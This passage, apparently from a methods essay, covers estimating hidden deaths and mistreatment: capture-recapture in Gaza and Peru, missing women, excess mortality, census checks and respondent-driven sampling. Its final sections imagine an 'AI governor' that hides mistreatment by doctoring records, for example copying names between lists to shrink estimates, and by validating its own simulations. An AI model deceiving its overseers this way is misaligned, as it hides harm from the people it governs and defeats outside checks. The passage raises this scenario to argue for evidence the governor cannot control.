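A third list shows how the other two are related. Among people with obituaries, analysts can see whether those on the hospital list were more or less likely to be on the survey list. They then assume that the relationship is equally strong among people without obituaries. Writing 1 for "on the list" and 0 for "not on it", in the order hospital, survey, obituary, the number missing from all three is

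$$n_{000} = \frac{n_{111}\,n_{100}\,n_{010}\,n_{001}}{n_{110}\,n_{101}\,n_{011}} = \frac{197 \times 19{,}048 \times 5{,}104 \times 1{,}469}{1{,}929 \times 1{,}173 \times 351} \approx 35{,}400$$

This brings the total to about 64,700, close to the 64,260 that Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues published in 2025 using more elaborate models. Dulce Rubio and colleagues handled missing ages and dates differently and estimated 59,441. Their estimate is 57% more than the ministry's official count of 37,877, though they describe it as about 26% more. It implies that the official count missed about 36% of the deaths.

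A survey that doesn't use the lists is a better check than another model. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) had interviewers ask 2,000 households who had died. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths over the first 15 months, according to Reuters (2026). The period is longer, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but UN Women's *The cost of war in Gaza on women and girls* (2026) reports that the different methods put the official undercount at 35% to 42%. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a narrow margin of error from any one method.

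### Peru's truth commission

From 1980 to 2000, Peru's government fought the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement that began its revolt in the poor Andean region of Ayacucho. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission later collected about 17,000 testimonies. Its report, *Hatun Willakuy*, describes the victims as part of a population that the state and urban society had historically ignored. Three-quarters of the dead spoke Quechua or another indigenous language as their mother tongue, compared with about one in six Peruvians overall.

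*Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) describes how the commission's statisticians combined its list of victims with five others, from the ombudsman, the Red Cross and three human rights organisations. A team of 18 people matched the records and found 21,951 different victims. The statisticians then divided the country into 59 areas to compare victims with similar chances of being listed. This left few names in each area, so they pooled the four smallest lists into one.

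The lists differed on who had done the killing. The commission attributed 51% of the deaths on its own list to the Shining Path and 34% to the state. On one human rights group's list, the shares were 2.5% and 92.5%. Most of the recorded Shining Path killings were only on the commission's list, so the lists overlapped too little to estimate the Shining Path's total directly. The statisticians instead estimated the combined total for the state and the Shining Path, then subtracted their estimate for the state.

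They estimated 69,280 deaths, with a margin of error from 61,007 to 77,551. They attributed 46% to the Shining Path, 30% to the state and the rest to other or unknown killers. The Irish Times' *Peru report says 69,000 died rebel violence* noted that the total was twice the previous official estimate. Even so, the dead were only about 0.3% of the population.

### Rendón's challenge and the reply

In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón objected to the subtraction. He estimated Shining Path killings directly in the nine areas with enough overlapping records and extrapolated to the others. His total was about 48,000 deaths, of which he attributed 18,341 to the Shining Path and the majority to the state.

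Two of the original statisticians, Manrique-Vallier and Ball, argued in *Reality and risk* (2019) that the nine areas were unrepresentative and that Rendón's figure for the Shining Path was impossible. They used a list that wasn't available in 2003, from a government project that had named 20,468 victims. Merged with the older lists, it gave 17,687 documented Shining Path killings, more than Rendón's estimate of 15,089, which also left out cases with an unknown perpetrator. When they statistically assigned perpetrators to those cases, as Rendón had done to reach 18,341, the documented number rose to 19,636.

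In his rejoinder, Rendón pointed out that 17,687 was much closer to his estimate of 18,341 than to the commission's 31,331, and within his margin of error of 15,637 to 21,045. But 17,687 leaves out the unknown cases, which his estimate includes. The better figure, 19,636, is also within his margin, but even if the true number were at the top of that margin, all the lists together would have missed only about 1,400 victims. This is hard to believe, because only 41% of the Shining Path victims on the older lists also appeared on the new one.

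Rendón's criticism of the subtraction was stronger. In 26 areas, the commission's chosen model predicted a negative number of killings for at least one combination of lists. By his count, only one of the 58 areas met the commission's own statistical standards, and he called for a retraction. *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC* (Ball, 2019) conceded that the commission's estimates could be improved, but said Rendón's method was worse.

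With the new list, nobody needs to subtract. HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), from the human rights group where Ball works, applies the two-list formula to Shining Path killings:

$$\frac{10{,}634 \times 13{,}342}{4{,}340} \approx 32{,}691$$

HRDAG warns against relying on this, because the lists weren't independent. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues used all seven lists and a model that sorts victims into hidden types with different chances of being listed. When they left out geography, they estimated that the state was responsible for 33,840 deaths. When they divided Peru into 12 regions, the estimate fell to 17,621. They later used finer boundaries, which one of them drew without seeing the results the other two calculated, to avoid choosing boundaries that gave a convenient answer.

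| Estimate | Total deaths | By the Shining Path | By the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2003 | 69,280 | 31,331 | 20,458 |
| Rendón, 2019 | about 48,000 | 18,341 | the majority |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, cautious | 58,234 | 33,736 | 22,331 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, less cautious | 65,958 | 34,267 | 29,391 |

Das, Kennedy and Jewell (2021) reanalysed the older lists in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*. They estimated a total of 68,874 deaths, but attributed more to the state than to the Shining Path. They attributed even more to unidentified killers, so their estimates don't settle which side killed more.

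All of these estimates are at least twice the number of victims the commission could name, so its lists seem to have missed most of the dead. The exact total is less certain. The last two rows of the table use the same data and differ only in their starting assumptions about how likely a list was to include a victim. Yet the cautious estimate's margin of error ends at 61,289, well below the less cautious estimate. The published margins leave out uncertainty about the assumptions, which can matter more than chance.

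*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that every estimate of a population's size from incomplete lists relies on an untestable assumption about how the people on the lists relate to the people on none of them. Two models can fit the lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. If researchers can't justify any assumption for their data, they shouldn't publish an estimate.

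### Comparing a count with what it should have been

Another way to find unrecorded harm is to compare how many people there are with how many there should be. In 1990 Amartya Sen used the ratio of women to men to estimate that more than 100 million women were "missing", mostly in Asia. Girls and women tend to survive better than boys and men if they get similar food and medical care, so a shortage of women suggests that they didn't get it, or that parents aborted or killed girls.

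Suppose a country has 510,000 men and 490,000 women. If comparable countries have 1.02 women for every man, this one should have 520,200 women, so 30,200 are missing. With a benchmark of 1.05, the number rises to 45,500. The dispute over Sen's figure was largely about this benchmark. The demographer Ansley Coale argued that the benchmark should reflect each country's birth rate and age structure, because slightly more boys than girls are born and a fast-growing population has many children. He estimated that about 60 million women were missing. Stephan Klasen and Claudia Wink later estimated about 101 million, using different assumptions and newer data.

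In 2005 the economist Emily Oster proposed a different explanation for up to half of the gap, that parents with hepatitis B have more sons. She withdrew this after further research in China found no such effect. Siwan Anderson and Debraj Ray then showed that many of India's missing women had died as adults, so selective abortion couldn't be the whole explanation. The method gave good evidence that something was badly wrong, but researchers needed other data to find the cause.

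Excess mortality applies the same idea to deaths, by subtracting the number expected in a normal year from the number that occurred. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, the official death toll stayed at 64 for months because it included only deaths that doctors had attributed to the storm. Researchers at George Washington University compared all registered deaths with the expected number and found 2,975 more over about five months. The government adopted that figure. A Harvard-led survey of 3,299 households had estimated 4,645, but with an uncertainty range of 793 to 8,498.

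Excess mortality, like any other total, can hide harm concentrated in a small group. If a country of 1,000,000 people normally has 8,000 deaths a year, 320 extra deaths raise the total by 4%, which a bad flu season could also do. If all 320 are among the 10,000 members of one sect, the sect's death rate has risen fivefold, but only someone who had death figures broken down by religion would notice.

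### Checking a census with a second survey

A census office can use capture-recapture to estimate how many people its census missed. After the count, it sends interviewers to a sample of areas and checks how many of the people they find are on the census list. Suppose the census correctly listed 900 people in one neighbourhood, and the later survey finds 500, of whom 450 are on the list. The estimated population is 900 × 500 / 450, or 1,000, so the census missed 10%.

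The US Census Bureau's follow-up survey to the 2020 census used this method in about 161,000 homes.

| Group | Net error in the 2020 census |
|---|---|
| Whole population | −0.24% |
| Asian | +2.62% |
| Non-Hispanic white | +1.64% |
| Children under 5 | −2.79% |
| Black | −3.30% |
| Hispanic | −4.99% |
| American Indian, on reservations | −5.64% |

About 18.8 million people had no correct record of their own. The net national error was only about 782,000 people because duplicates, other mistaken entries and guesses about homes that hadn't answered offset nearly all of those omissions in the total.

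The follow-up survey also has gaps. It left out prisons, nursing homes and remote parts of Alaska, and someone who hides from a census taker will probably hide from the next interviewer too. The Bureau partly corrects for people missed both times by using Sen's method of comparing the number of men with the number of women, since men are more likely to be missed twice.

### Finding people through people they know

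A hidden group has no list to sample from, but its members often know each other. In 1997 the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn proposed respondent-driven sampling. Researchers interview a few members and give each a few coupons to pass on to other members. Anyone who brings in a coupon is paid for an interview and given coupons of their own, and their recruiter gets a small reward. Researchers can reach hundreds of people this way without collecting any names.

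People with many acquaintances are more likely to receive a coupon, so each person's answer counts in inverse proportion to the number of group members they know, $d_i$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{yes}} 1/d_i}{\sum_{i} 1/d_i}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 respondents have been evicted and know 20 members each, while the other 40 know 10 each. The raw eviction rate is 60%. The weighted rate is 3/(3 + 4), or about 43%.

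The correction assumes that people report their contacts accurately and choose among them at random. But people tend to recruit others like themselves, so the results can depend on who was recruited first. Isolated people may never get a coupon. In a test in rural Uganda, Nicky McCreesh and colleagues recruited 927 men from a population they had already surveyed in full. The sample was broadly representative, but it underrepresented younger and richer men, and the weighting usually did not improve the estimates. Only 50% to 74% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

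This method describes a group without showing its size. Researchers can draw two such samples and apply capture-recapture, but *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) points out that the samples aren't independent if the people who start the two chains are connected. A worse problem for a persecuted group is that the coupons show who knows whom, which is information the police would want.

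### What one case can prove

Suppose an AI governor claims that no one is mistreated. One verified case of mistreatment would refute this. A high mean wellbeing score doesn't support the claim, because some people could still be badly off. In a country of a million people scored from 0 to 100, the mean could be as high as 99.9999 with one person at zero. A low mean doesn't refute the claim either, because people can be badly off without anyone mistreating them.

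Complaints, court cases and newspaper reports can supply the counterexample, and their chance of doing so rises with the number of victims. If each of 10,000 victims has one chance in a thousand of getting their story verified and published, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

With 100 victims, it is only about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the victims' chances are independent. If one censor reads every story, that censor may block them all.

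A single case doesn't show how common a harm is. The number of complaints is also a poor guide, because complaints can rise when people come to trust the complaints office or fall when they fear it. But a case helps investigators decide where to look. In Jharkhand, publicity about one girl's death preceded the survey of cancelled ration cards.

Reporting can be dangerous. *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* found that in the first week of the war, journalists died at 5.7 times the rate of adults in general.

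### Sen on famine and democracy

Sen claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argued that famines are fairly easy to prevent, and that a government facing elections and newspapers has the information and the motive to prevent them. China's government had neither during the famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and at one point the leadership believed it had 100 million tons more grain than it did.

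Critics offer several counterexamples. People died of hunger in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 under elected governments that were slow to admit the crisis. In Sudan, a famine in 1988 killed perhaps 250,000 people, mostly displaced southerners, under an elected government that was fighting a war in the south.

Sen's defenders reply that the crises in Malawi and Niger were comparatively small and their democracies new. They add that Sudan's democracy was hardly functioning, because war had prevented voting in much of the south. These points are reasonable, but if "functioning" comes to mean "responds to hunger", Sen's claim is true by definition. The defenders also concede a lot in their reply about Sudan, because elections did little for a minority whose suffering lost the government few votes.

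The weaker claim, that a free press makes relief more likely, has better support. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that when harvests fell in India, states with higher newspaper circulation increased food distribution more. But Sen and Jean Drèze observed that India's press and elections, which seemed to prevent famines, did much less to reduce everyday malnutrition. Newspapers report sudden disasters, but they usually don't report that a hill district's death rate has been high for thirty years.

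### Evidence outside the governor's control

All these methods become weaker if the governor holds the records. Suppose it ran both the charity and the exiles' group in the first example and copied 700 names from the exiles' list onto the charity's. The charity's list would then have 2,700 names and the exiles' list 1,500, with 1,000 in common, and the estimate would fall from 10,000 to 4,050. Every name would be real, so checking individual entries wouldn't reveal the copying.

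Outsiders therefore need lists that the governor didn't compile. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used lists from a doctors' union and activists, among others. Two of the lists drew on social media, so they were partly connected, and all of them may have missed small towns. Independent lists would be even harder to get under an AI governor. If copies of one system kept the hospital, school and police records, they could all overlook the same people, which would make the three lists little more useful than one.

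Interviewers need safe access to households. A survey of the camps would be worthless if guards listened, and even techniques such as list experiments only work if people trust the method. To estimate excess mortality and missing women, outsiders need a baseline that the governor can't revise, such as copies of old death registers kept abroad.

Critics also need the raw data. Peru's commission published anonymised records, which let Rendón and others challenge its results, but matching new lists to the old ones required names that only the ombudsman could release. The agency that made the government's own list closed in 2006 and its digital archive was lost, so Manrique-Vallier and colleagues rebuilt the database by scanning four published volumes.

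### Simulated populations

A governor without data on a group could use a language model to simulate the group's members. Researchers already give a model a description of a person and have it answer survey questions in that person's place. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model's answers to a standard social survey matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

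However, the model could draw on a long interview with every person it imitated. For people nobody has interviewed, it has to rely on what others have written about them or on people who seem similar. If the governor secretly cut the food supply to a camp last month, no simulation based on text written before then could reveal it.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue against relying on simulations of marginalised groups. They say such simulations can't be tested against an independent ground truth, because the historical data are a product of discriminatory policy. Once a simulated result enters the official record, later models may use it as established fact. An accurate simulation could also be dangerous, since a hostile government could use it to find the most effective way to deport immigrants.

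They would not use these simulations in significant policy decisions unless the group has helped produce the data and the results have been checked against what its members report. They also want someone other than the party that commissioned a simulation to control its validation, which would prevent a governor from validating its own simulations.

Their paper offers an argument but no experiments, and its claim about ground truth is too strong. Researchers can interview members of a marginalised group and compare their answers with the model's, which is roughly what the paper recommends. But those interviews would be better evidence of mistreatment than the simulation. A model might still help by testing the wording of a questionnaire or suggesting which districts to visit first, because a wrong guess there would only waste a trip.
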